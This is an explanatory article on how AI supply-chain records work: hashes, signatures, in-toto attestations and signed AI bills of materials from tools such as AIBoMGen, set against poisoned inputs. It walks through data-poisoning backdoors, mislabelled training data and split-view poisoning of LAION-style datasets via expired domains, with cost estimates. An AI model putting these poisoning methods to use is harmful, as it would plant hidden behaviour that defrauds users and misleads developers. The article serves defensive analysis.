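# Oversight tools that faithfully record flawed inputs they assume are trusted

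## What a record of an AI system's inputs can prove

Developers build AI systems largely from parts that other people made, including text and images from the web, pretrained models and thousands of software packages. They track these parts with recording tools, meaning any layer that documents or monitors an AI system, such as a component inventory, build log, model description, scan result or test score. Buyers, auditors and regulators consult these records when deciding whether to rely on a system. Many recording tools accurately record whatever inputs they receive but don't check whether those inputs are flawed.

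Suppose a company trains a model on a public dataset of support conversations so that it can answer customers' questions about payments. A few weeks earlier, a stranger added several hundred conversations to the dataset. In each one, the customer's question contains the same odd phrase and the answer gives the stranger's bank details. This is data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The company's software computes a hash of the dataset (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), trains the model, and writes an AI bill of materials, a structured inventory of the datasets, base models, software and settings that went into the model. The company then signs the inventory. When a customer checks it some months later, the dataset's name and address are correct, the hash matches and the signature is valid. But the model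 has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and it gives the stranger's bank details to anyone who types the odd phrase.

Everything in the record is true, including the dataset's identity and origin. But the dataset was flawed, whether deliberately or accidentally, and no one examined its content for flaws. The same thing can happen with AIBoMGen, a research tool that generates signed inventories of this kind.

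### From collected data to a running system

The dataset in this example is an artifact, meaning a file or dataset that one step produces and another uses. The steps form a supply chain, with earlier steps upstream and later ones downstream. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) maps that chain from data collection to the finished service. A simplified version follows.

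| Step | What happens | Artifact it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web crawlers, data vendors and internal systems supply raw material | Raw documents, with notes of source and time |
| Labelling | People or programs attach answers, rankings or quality scores | Labelled dataset |
| Preparation | Software filters the data, removes duplicates and cuts text into tokens | Training and test sets; tokenizer file |
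| Training | An algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights, to fit the data | Checkpoint, the file of weights |
| Adaptation | Developers fine-tune, imitate or merge existing checkpoints | Adapter, smaller "student" model or merged checkpoint |
| Evaluation | Test suites put questions to the checkpoint | Scores and test reports |
| Distribution | A registry such as Hugging Face Hub hosts the model, and users convert it to other formats | Published model file and converted copies |
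| Integration | Developers add prompts, document search, filters and outside tools | Prompt templates, search index, configuration files |
| Deployment | Servers answer users' requests | Logs and user feedback, which return to collection |

A flaw can enter at any row and change form in the rows below. In the example, the poison starts as readable text, and a person who came across one of the planted conversations might notice it. After training, it exists only as slight changes to a very large number of weights. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a reader can work out from their contents, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone.

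The same name can also refer to different versions of a source or model. A website or data vendor can change its content without issuing a new version number, and the change goes unnoticed in every dataset that draws on that source unless someone recorded its state at the time. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs on smaller machines, slightly changes the model's behaviour, but the quantised model often circulates under the original name.

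### Hashes and signatures

People who check an artifact may want to know four separate things: whether the file is unchanged, whether it came from a particular party, whether a particular process made it, and whether it is sound. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives standard wording for such claims. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash. A provenance claim ties it to a process and a set of inputs, where provenance means an artifact's recorded origin and production history. A property claim attributes a quality to the model, such as a test score. All three end with "as attested by identity A", so their reliability depends on who A is.

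A hash shows whether a file has changed. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same output. Large models consist of many files, so CoSAI recommends a manifest that lists a hash for each one. The recipient recomputes the hashes and accepts the model only if all of them match. Hashing doesn't check what the contents mean, so if a file was already poisoned when it was hashed, the hash identifies the poisoned version exactly.

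A hash alone also doesn't establish who published it, since an attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash printed beside it. A signature addresses this by proving cryptographically that the holder of a particular key endorsed a particular hash or statement. The older practice required developers to guard a private key for years. Sigstore's *Security model* describes a substitute, now common in open-source software, that relies on accounts people already have. The signer logs in through a provider such as GitHub or Google, and a certificate authority named Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate that binds the account to a fresh key. The signer uses the key once and can then throw it away. A public log named Rekor, to which entries can only be added, keeps the signature and the time. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* reports that in 2025 the project worked with NVIDIA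 and others to extend the method to machine-learning models.

All such schemes depend on a root of trust, a component that is trusted without being checked. Sigstore's is a set of master keys held by five people from different companies and universities. Verification also depends on the login providers, because Fulcio accepts a valid login as sufficient proof of identity. Someone who steals a developer's account can therefore obtain a genuine certificate. The theft can be detected from the public logs if someone checks them.

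The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the main public repository of Python software. According to its *Security model and considerations*, a valid signature proves only that someone had access to an identity while building the package, and users must decide for themselves whether to trust that identity. An automatic check can still use this information to flag a package if every past release came from one code repository and the newest comes from another. Such a change may mean that an attacker has taken control of the project.

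### Attestations about process

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, such as which process produced it and from which inputs. Much of the software industry uses a format from the in-toto project, whose *Statement layer specification* divides a statement into a subject (the artifact's name and hash) and a predicate (the claim itself). A chain of these statements lets a verifier check that authorised people carried out each planned step and that nothing changed between steps.

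SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that uses this format for build records and grades them in levels of increasing strictness. Its guiding principle is to trust platforms and verify artifacts. A security engineer studies a build server thoroughly once and decides to trust its signing key. From then on, software accepts whatever that server signs. Hardening a platform is slow manual work, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each artifact, and checking a signature takes almost no effort. This approach also makes the build server a root of trust for everything that passes through it.

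Under its own specification, SLSA does not cover the quality of the source code or producers who intend harm, and an artifact's level is independent of the levels of its components. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog, makes the general point that a valid signature on any kind of evidence shows that a known signer produced the payload and that it has not changed since, but does not show whether the payload is true or complete.

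### Inventories, model cards and scans

A software bill of materials collects many such claims in one document. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies abroad, compares it to a list of ingredients and adds a hash for each component and a signature by the list's author to the elements it calls for. When a flaw in a package becomes public, a company can search its inventories for every product that contains the package. This works because the package has a name and the flaw is listed in a vulnerability database. A dataset poisoned last week has no such listing, so the search would miss it.

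In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) drew up a longer list for AI systems. It has ten fields for a dataset, including its hash, licence, statistical properties and provenance, which covers how the creators collected, processed and labelled the data. None of the ten is for the results of a search for poisoned or mislabelled entries, although a separate security field can mention controls that a developer used when curating data. The group considers the inventory insufficient on its own and wants organisations to connect it to scanners and security advisories.

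Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents on a model's intended use, performance and limitations. They bear more directly on whether a model is sound because they report how it behaved, but the producer usually writes them. In its paper, CoSAI suggests signing the card, which lets readers check who signed it and whether its wording has changed since. CoSAI also states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and that producers still have to test.

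A scan does vet an input, because it examines the contents. It might search a model file for hidden program code, or a dataset for known malicious links. A clean result is evidence, but only about the flaws the scanner can recognise and only about the file as it stood when scanned. A scanner that looks for program code would miss the flaw in the payments model, because that flaw lies in the values of ordinary weights.

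### How much a valid record should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a precise way to state what a record adds. Suppose that 1% of the datasets submitted to some recording tool are poisoned, and that clean and poisoned datasets alike always receive a valid record, because the tool hashes and signs whatever arrives. Out of 10,000 datasets, 100 are poisoned and 9,900 are clean, and all 10,000 have valid records. A buyer who sees a valid record has learned nothing about which group the dataset belongs to:

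P(poisoned | record) = (1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 0.01

Looking at the record doesn't change the buyer's 1% chance that the inputs were poisoned. Evidence changes a probability only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and the buyer was certain to see this record whether or not the inputs were poisoned.

Checking a dataset's content, by contrast, can lower the chance that it is poisoned. Suppose a test catches 90% of poisoned datasets and wrongly rejects 1% of clean ones. Of the original 10,000 datasets, 100 of which are poisoned, 10 poisoned and 9,801 clean ones pass. A dataset that passes therefore has about a 0.1% chance of being poisoned, down from 1%.

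Suppose instead that an attacker swaps 1% of the files after the producer has signed them. A swapped file has essentially no chance of reproducing the signed hash, so a match lowers the probability of a swap from 1% to practically zero. The producer's record is the same as in the first calculation, but here the flaw came after the hash instead of before it.

In practice, valid records may be more common among clean datasets than poisoned ones. CoSAI argues that signing creates accountability, because users who catch a producer in a false claim can stop trusting its signature. Careful producers may therefore sign more often than careless or malicious ones. If 95% of clean datasets and only 80% of poisoned ones had a valid record, finding one would lower the chance that a dataset was poisoned from 1% to about 0.84%. These percentages are invented to show the direction of the effect. A valid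 record can thus provide a little indirect evidence that a dataset is sound. That evidence comes from signers' habits, and it is weakest when the signer is an honest victim, like the company with the support conversations, which made no false claim.

Records are more useful indirectly, because they can carry the results of vetting to later users. SLSA describes the concern as whether the code a user runs is the same code that someone scanned. If a reviewer examines a dataset and signs a report that includes the dataset's hash, every later user can confirm that the report is about their copy. Without the hash, the review might concern some other version, but the hash conveys no finding about the data unless someone has reviewed it.

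### Many inputs, each probably sound

The payments model example involved only one dataset, but a real system has many inputs. If a system depends on 20 inputs and each independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.99^20, or about 82%. So there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one input is flawed, even though each looked safe on its own.

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, so a flaw in one doesn't change the chance of a flaw in another. This is often false in practice. Two datasets may draw on the same poisoned website, and a dozen packages may come from the same compromised build server. Without the assumption, the risk remains but its size is less certain. The chance that all 20 inputs are sound could be anywhere from 80%, if no two flaws ever occurred together, to 99%, if flaws always occurred in all the inputs at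 once.

An inventory can have far more than twenty items. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems pulls in 11,508 packages, counting indirect dependencies. If each package had a 99.99% chance of being sound, and again assuming independence, the chance that all of them are sound would be about 32%. This is not an estimate of real risk, because nobody has measured the 99.99% figure and many flaws would be in code that a given system never runs. But it shows why a good reason to trust each item on a long inventory is not necessarily a good reason to trust the whole.

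### Why trained weights are harder to check than software

An outsider can test a claim about how ordinary software was built without trusting whoever made the claim. The outsider compiles the same source code in the same build environment and compares the result's hash with the original's. If the build is reproducible, meaning it gives identical output every time, a mismatch exposes tampering.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that trained weights offer no such test, and they call this the verifiability gap. The gap arises because computers store most fractions approximately and round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines the results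 can differ between chips and even between runs. These differences compound over millions of training steps, so two runs that faithfully follow the same recipe end with different weights.

Suppose an attacker takes over a legitimate training cluster and plants a backdoor during the run. The cluster still issues its usual valid attestations. A suspicious customer who repeats the training on clean machines will get a different hash, but this would also happen if the original run were honest, so the mismatch doesn't help the customer tell whether the original run was compromised. According to the paper, in-toto and SLSA don't close this gap, because they only shift trust from the weights to whoever attests to the training.

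Cesarano and Monperrus consider shrinking the unverifiable part the most practical remedy. Preparing data, converting formats and quantising weights can all be deterministic, so outsiders can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training step then has to rely on attestation. They also mention statistical comparison between runs and special hardware that attests to what it executed, but note that neither yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

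Their description fits common practice, but they go too far in ruling out any comparison of outputs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people overstate the randomness of machine learning. With fixed random seeds and the right settings, training can repeat exactly on one type of machine with one software version. The report on a large Chinese model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes custom routines that give bit-identical results, which its developers value mainly for debugging. An outside auditor seldom owns the producer's machines, so results also need to match across different hardware, which is harder to achieve. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a method for exactly reproducing a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, if the auditor knows which GPU did the original work.

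Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, applied the idea to the pretraining of an entire language model. Their company, Gensyn, wrote a library that performs every sum in the same order on all supported hardware, which makes it somewhat slower, and computes each random number from a seed and a position instead of using the chip's own generator. They also kept the training text in the same order regardless of the number of machines. The model has 1.61 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They released it with the full pretraining dataset, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor with a single consumer machine can replay any one step and compare the result with the published one bit for bit. No single machine could feasibly replay the whole run, so the plan is for many auditors to replay different steps, and the assurance covers only the steps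 that somebody has replayed.

A complete audit shows whether the producer trained the model as declared, without requiring anyone to trust the producer. An undisclosed batch of data or a later edit to the weights would cause a mismatch, but poison in the declared dataset would go undetected. If the payments company had trained its model this way, every auditor would have fed in the stranger's several hundred conversations at the same steps, arrived at the same backdoored weights and reported a perfect match. The auditors would have had the full dataset, however, and one of them might have found the poisoned conversations by reading it.

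## A signed bill of materials for a model trained on bad data: AIBoMGen

An outsider can get evidence about a training run without repeating it if someone trustworthy observes the run as it happens. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) describes a platform built for this at Ghent University and the Belgian research institute imec. The paper points out that developers write model cards by hand, and that services such as Google Colab and AWS SageMaker produce no cryptographic evidence of what a model was trained on, so buyers have to trust the developer's account. The developer gives AIBoMGen the data and settings, and the platform runs the training and writes the AI bill of materials itself, acting as a neutral observer and the root of trust.

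AIBoMGen is a prototype not intended for production use. Its code release, Vandendriessche's *AIBoMGen* (2025), was part of a master's dissertation. The example below is therefore invented, but each step follows the published design.

### One job, from upload to signature

Suppose a pipe manufacturer wants a model that finds cracked welds in photographs. It has 50,000 photos labelled "cracked" or "intact", and 5,000 of them show cracks. One labeller has a friend whose workshop often leaves hairline cracks in its welds. To help the workshop's pipes pass inspection, he changes the labels on 1,000 photos of hairline cracks to "intact". Now 2% of the labels are wrong, and a fifth of the cracked welds are labelled intact.

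An engineer unaware of this submits the dataset to AIBoMGen, along with a base model and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The platform's web interface accepts files and settings but no program code, because someone who could run their own code on the training machine could skip the recording steps or falsify the record. As a result, developers can use only approved workflows, which currently cover classification and regression on images and tables with the TensorFlow library.

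A scheduler assigns the job to a worker, a machine that trains the model inside a container (an isolated environment for running software). The platform also validates the dataset's structure and content to guard against malformed data. This check can reject a corrupt image or a misspelt label, but the 1,000 altered entries pass because they are ordinary photos with a permitted label.

During training, the worker notes the settings, the software environment and the resources used. It then completes the record in four steps:

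1. It computes a SHA-256 hash of every artifact, including the dataset, the trained model, the performance metrics and the logs.
2. It writes these hashes into an in-toto link file, an attestation that ties the inputs of the training step to its outputs, and signs the file.
3. It generates the bill of materials in CycloneDX, a standard machine-readable format, adds a reference to the link file, and signs the result.
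4. It uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to, and reports that the job is complete.

### What a verifier sees

The manufacturer sells the model to a customer, who wants to check it. AIBoMGen offers four checks, and the weld model passes all of them:

- **The bill of materials.** The platform checks its format and signature, and then the link file it refers to. Nobody has altered either document.
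- **The link file alone.** The platform checks the signatures and whether the recorded steps followed the planned layout, which they did.
- **A single file.** The customer uploads the dataset, and the platform compares its hash with the one in the link file. They match, because this is the same file with the same wrong labels.
- **Everything in storage.** The platform fetches all the artifacts listed in the link file and recomputes their hashes. These match too.

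If the labeller later confessed and the manufacturer corrected the 1,000 labels, the corrected dataset would fail the third check. That would be the right result, since the model never trained on the corrected version. But a customer who took a match as a sign of quality would prefer the dataset that still had the wrong labels.

The customer could also read the individual fields. The table compares them with those from a run on correctly labelled photos. The values are invented and the hashes are shortened.

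| Field | Correct labels | 2% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash | 9c41… | e07b… |
| Base model hash | 5d2a… | 5d2a… |
| Settings | TensorFlow, 50 epochs, batch size 32 | The same |
| Container image | The same | The same |
| Known vulnerabilities in the container, from the Trivy scanner | None | None |
| Trained model hash | 71fe… | b38c… |
| Accuracy on test photos | 97% | 97% |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |

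Only two hashes differ, and they would also differ if the manufacturer had added one correctly labelled photo. To recognise e07b… as a problem, the customer would need to know the hash of a correctly labelled version of the dataset, or find e07b… on a list of bad datasets.

The accuracy figure describes how the model behaves, but the platform can correctly record a figure that favours the worse model. If the manufacturer tests the model on a random fifth of the same photos, about 200 of those 10,000 photos will have the wrong label. A model that recognised every crack would disagree with these labels and score about 98%, while a model that had learned to treat the relabelled hairline cracks as intact could score 100%.

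### Speed and resistance to tampering

Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the platform on one machine with a consumer graphics card. They varied the number of epochs from 5 to 100 and timed the training and the generation of the record. Jobs with 5 epochs took 13.5 seconds in total on average, and jobs with 100 epochs took 231 seconds. Generating the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds, so its share of the total fell from about 3% to less than 0.2% as the jobs got longer. The record was also small compared with the dataset and the model.

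These timings show that longer training doesn't slow down the recording, but larger files could. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) measured hashing separately in *Laminator*, a related system discussed below. Hashing took about 6 milliseconds for a 2-megabyte dataset and 1.1 seconds for a 100-megabyte one, but it was still a negligible share of the time in their longer training runs.

Vandendriessche and colleagues report that AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artifacts. A sound hash function and signature scheme should make this possible, provided that someone runs the checks and the signing key remains secret. The paper also examines five classes of threat.

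The first class of threat is input tampering. A model file in the Keras format can contain a layer that runs arbitrary code when the file is loaded, so the platform loads models in a safe mode inside a container. The second is process tampering, where an attacker interferes with the training itself. The platform gives its containers minimal privileges and read-only files, but an attacker who broke out of a container could still corrupt a run. The third is artifact tampering, where an attacker changes the results after training. Hashes and signatures expose these changes unless the attacker has stolen the signing key. The fourth is stolen logins, which the paper treats as the login provider's responsibility. The prototype has no alerts for suspicious activity. The fifth is unknown flaws in the platform, which the evaluation does not cover.

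Bad data belongs to the first class. The paper says that "malicious but valid datasets" will evade detection because the system does not check data quality or intent. Unlike most of the other weaknesses, this one doesn't require the attacker to defeat any safeguard. An attacker must escape the container to corrupt a run and must have the key to forge a record. The dishonest labeller needed to do neither and may never have heard of AIBoMGen, and the engineer who uploaded his labels used the platform as its designers intended.

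### The case for recording without vetting

AIBoMGen does address the problem of developers who misreport how they trained a model. A developer who trained on scraped photos could not pass the model off as trained on a licensed collection, because the hash in the signed record would not match that collection. This is an improvement over a handwritten model card, but it doesn't help when someone upstream has deceived an honest developer.

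*De “voedingswaarde” van AI*, a Dutch-language summary by AIBoMGen's creator, likens the record to a list of ingredients, as CISA does for software inventories. The comparison also fits the tool's limits, since an ingredient list can include flour without showing that it was mouldy. The summary and the paper cite the abuse images that Stanford researchers found in the LAION-5B dataset as a reason to keep such records. AIBoMGen could have recorded that a model used this dataset, but it would not have found the images.

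The paper proposes adding external audits or AI-based tools that look for poisoned or biased data. In the weld example, even a small audit would probably work. If an experienced welder checked 200 random photos, the chance of finding at least one wrong label would be 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. On average the welder would find four, all of them cracked welds labeled intact. A few errors don't prove fraud, but errors all in the same direction would be a good reason to look further. The manufacturer could have arranged this check before uploading anything. The platform's operator could not easily do it for every customer, because the next dataset might contain X-rays or loan applications and need a different expert.

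The paper also suggests a compliance checker that would analyse the bills of materials and vulnerability reports of finished jobs and decide automatically whether each job meets requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act. As described, this checker would rely on the same records as the customer and would not examine the data. The weld model's records are complete and correctly signed, so nothing in them would lead the checker to flag the labels.

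The paper overstates how much AIBoMGen helps with consent, licensing and harmful content when it says the record can include them as explicit, verifiable fields. The platform monitors the training, so it can verify a hash or a batch size, but not whether the people in a photo agreed to its use. If the developer supplies that information, the platform's signature doesn't show that it is true.

The strongest argument for recording is that it helps after someone discovers a problem. If the labeller confesses a year later, the manufacturer can search its records for e07b… and find every model trained on that exact file. The search would miss a model trained on a copy with one photo removed, because that copy has a different hash. It might also miss models that other developers built from the manufacturer's model, since AIBoMGen does not yet link the records of successive models. Vandendriessche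 and colleagues list such links as future work.

### What comparable tools take on trust

Retraining a model to check its bill of materials is rarely practical, so the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* concludes that either a trusted third party or trusted hardware must certify each step of training. AIBoMGen relies on a third party, while three similar projects rely on hardware. A fourth similar project, ALOHA, does not observe training.

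| Tool | Basis of the record | What a verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | The model's page on Hugging Face | The person who wrote the page |
| AIBoMGen | A platform that runs the training | The platform's operator and signing key |
| AICert | A security module in a rented cloud machine | The cloud provider and AICert's own software |
| Atlas | A protected area of a processor, plus a public log | The hardware, the log's operator and its list of known good hashes |
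| Laminator | A protected area of a processor | The processor's manufacturer and outside certifiers |

A record can contain very little when nobody observes the training. *ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that downloads a model's description from Hugging Face and converts it to CycloneDX. In a test on a random sample of 312 popular models, only 28% of the resulting records named a dataset, and 13% included a performance measure. Most of the missing information was also missing from the models' descriptions. D'Avino and colleagues conclude that the output is "only as reliable as the input it receives". If the weld model's page said that experts had checked every label, ALOHA might copy the sentence into its record.

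Even a complete record of this type can be wrong. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used a similar generator from the security organisation OWASP. The study checked that each record was readable and had the expected fields, then measured its completeness. A record that named the wrong dataset could do well on both tests. ALOHA writes its record from a description after publication, while AIBoMGen writes its record from the files themselves during training. The list from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes a field that would at least help readers tell these approaches apart, since it covers the stage at which someone generated the inventory and the data available at the time.

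### Whether trusted hardware helps

Trusted hardware mainly protects against a dishonest operator. AIBoMGen signs everything with a single key, so an operator who controlled that key could sign a false record. Atlas and Laminator run the work in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. The processor signs a statement about which code it ran, using a key that the operator cannot extract unless the protection fails.

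Vandendriessche and colleagues chose not to require such hardware because it adds cost, ties users to particular suppliers, and has a history of side-channel attacks. These attacks extract secrets by measuring indirect effects of a computation, such as its timing. Their design would let an operator add a trusted execution environment later, but adding one would not help with the weld dataset, because the operator was honest and the labels were wrong before the upload.

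AICert, a tool from the French company Mithril Security, uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that stores hashes of the software a machine loads. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the module also stores hashes of the training inputs and the finished model, and the cloud provider signs the collected values. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* warns that the tool does not audit code or data for backdoors or poison, and leaves that inspection to users and the AI community.

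The company is less careful in its marketing. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet writes that the tool finally lets developers prove they did not train a model on copyrighted or biased data. That is true only if someone also searches the data for such material, because AICert shows only which files the model came from.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a paper from Intel Labs, describes a system that comes closer to checking its inputs. It compares the hash of each incoming artifact with a "golden value", a hash already on record as good. If the manufacturer had registered its dataset before the labeller changed it, Atlas would have detected the change. But if the manufacturer had registered the dataset afterwards, the golden value would have been the hash of the bad version, and Atlas would have rejected the corrected one.

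The paper counts data poisoning among its threats. Its example is a malicious cloud provider that poisons the data during processing. Trusted hardware helps in this case because the provider can't alter the protected computation unnoticed. But Atlas assumes that the operator of the log maintains accurate golden values, so someone still has to decide that a dataset is good before its hash goes on the list.

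Laminator offers the best argument that hardware can contribute to input quality. Duddu and colleagues explain that it can attest to any property that a Python program can compute. The program runs in the protected area, and the processor signs the result together with the dataset's hash. A customer can then rely on the result without seeing the data, which may be confidential. In their tests on two small datasets, this added at most about 2% to the computation time.

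Such a program could count the labels on the weld photos and attest that 8% show cracks. The count would match the labels, but the true figure is 10%. A customer who knew from factory records that about one weld in ten was cracked might notice the gap and ask about it. The manufacturer could also run a more sophisticated program that searches for suspicious labels, and the customer would know that the result was not invented.

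The hardware can't make the program better at finding errors, though. Duddu and colleagues note that attestation guarantees which computation took place but not that it was correct. If the search program is poor at recognising hairline cracks, the processor will still sign its clean result.

Laminator accepts certificates from outside organisations for qualities that no program can compute, such as a dataset's origin or its suitability for a particular use. The customer then has to trust the certifier's judgement as well as the processor. Laminator can verify who signed a certificate, but not whether the certifier looked at the photos closely enough to notice the cracks.

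## A dataset published as a list of links: LAION-5B

AIBoMGen and similar tools hash the dataset a developer provides. For LAION-5B, the dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, such a hash would not cover any images, because the published file is a table of web addresses and captions. LAION, a German non-profit, released the table in 2022 with about 5.85 billion entries. Anyone training on the images has to download them from the websites that host them.

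### How LAION compiled the table

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built *LAION-5B* from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software searched the pages for images with alt text, a short description for people who cannot see the image. About 300 small cloud machines downloaded the images. The software dropped very small images and very short captions, then ran the rest through CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits a picture. The software discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images.

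Suppose one of the pages belonged to a bicycle shop and had a photo with the alt text "red touring bicycle". The photo shows a red bicycle, so the pair scores well, and the photo's address and caption go into the table without a person looking at the pair.

Nobody could have reviewed billions of images by hand, so LAION relied on automatic filters. One was meant to remove illegal content. Another estimated how likely each image was to be sexual and flagged about 3% of them. The team kept offensive but legal images and tagged them so that researchers could study them. Schuhmann and colleagues warned developers not to rely on the tags to create a safe subset. They also wrote that LAION-5B was not a finished product and recommended it only for academic research, but companies trained commercial image generators on it.

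Each entry in the original table had an identifier, the image's address, caption, height and width, the CLIP score, and the scores from the sexual-content and watermark detectors. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, LAION discarded the pictures after computing the scores, and users rebuild the collection with a free download tool named img2dataset.

A downloader could therefore verify very little. Hashing the table would show whether two people had the same list. The downloader could also compare a picture's dimensions with the listed ones or run CLIP again, but anyone substituting a different picture could read the listed values and match them. The downloader had to assume that each address still returned the picture LAION had scored, and that this picture had been acceptable to begin with.

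### Replacing a picture after the crawl

Suppose the bicycle shop closes and stops paying for its domain name. Once the registration lapses, anyone can register the name and put any picture at the old address. People who download the dataset afterwards will get the new picture with the caption "red touring bicycle". *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) named this split-view poisoning because the downloader's view of the data differs from the curator's. The attacker can't edit captions or add entries, but can choose domains whose images have captions that suit the attack.

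Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets in 2022. All ten contained images on domains that had expired, and older datasets usually had more of them. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Exact hashes of the images at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 0.29% | No |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | No |
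| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | No |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | No |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | No |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | Yes |

Not every expired domain was for sale, and prices varied. The team estimated that an attacker who started with the domains that had the most images per dollar could control 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images, and a share of that size had been enough to plant a backdoor in earlier experiments.

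Replacing a picture affects only people who download it afterwards, so the researchers also measured how often people were still downloading the datasets. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each with a "not found" error. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. People rarely downloaded the billion-image datasets whole and more often used smaller datasets drawn from them, so poisoned pictures in LAION-2B-en could also have reached people who had never opened its table.

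The team looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. For Conceptual Captions, they had the original pictures, and the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker because nobody had saved the original pictures, so the team had to compare CLIP's numerical summaries of them. By this measure, about 183 million of the dataset's 408 million images had changed within nine months of its release. The team examined only a few thousand of the affected domains, so a small attack could have gone unnoticed among the rest.

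Their other attack requires only brief control of a website. Many language models train on Wikipedia, usually on a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia instead of the live pages. Editors typically undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program reaches the article before they do, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. The program worked through articles in a fixed order on known dates, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They combined these predictions with records of how quickly editors had undone past edits, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

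Everyone who downloads a Wikipedia snapshot gets the same file, so its hash will match even if the snapshot contains a poisoned article. Carlini and colleagues suggested capturing the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors. They estimated that extending the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

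### A hash for every picture

To stop split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues proposed adding a SHA-256 hash of each picture to the table. The download tool hashes each file it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the listed one. If a stranger bought the bicycle shop's domain and replaced the photo, the tool would reject the replacement.

The check would also reject the original photo if the shop had compressed it to make its pages load faster. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A developer who insisted on exact matches would have lost 1.8 million pictures that were still online, most of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses an image, would let the developer keep many of these. But an attacker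 can design a poisoned picture to have nearly the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues considered it inadequate against deliberate substitution.

If the shop's photo had already been poisoned or illegal when the curator hashed it, the check would accept it and reject a clean replacement.

The maintainers of LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B and two Conceptual Captions datasets adopted the proposal and released SHA-256 hashes. Carlini and colleagues added an option to img2dataset that checks them. But hashes have no effect unless the download tool checks them. PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, already had hashes, yet only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Three large image-and-text datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

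The date of hashing also matters. LAION assembled the dataset in 2022 and states that it computed the hashes in early 2023, after learning of the attack (LAION, 2024). If it hashed freshly downloaded pictures, any picture substituted in the intervening months would have received a valid hash. Hashing a copy saved earlier would have avoided this.

### Illegal images in the first crawl

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) showed that some of LAION-5B's links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of technology. He said in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), that people in the field had exchanged anecdotes about such images for some time. Nobody had measured the problem, partly because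 the law forbids researchers from searching for this material.

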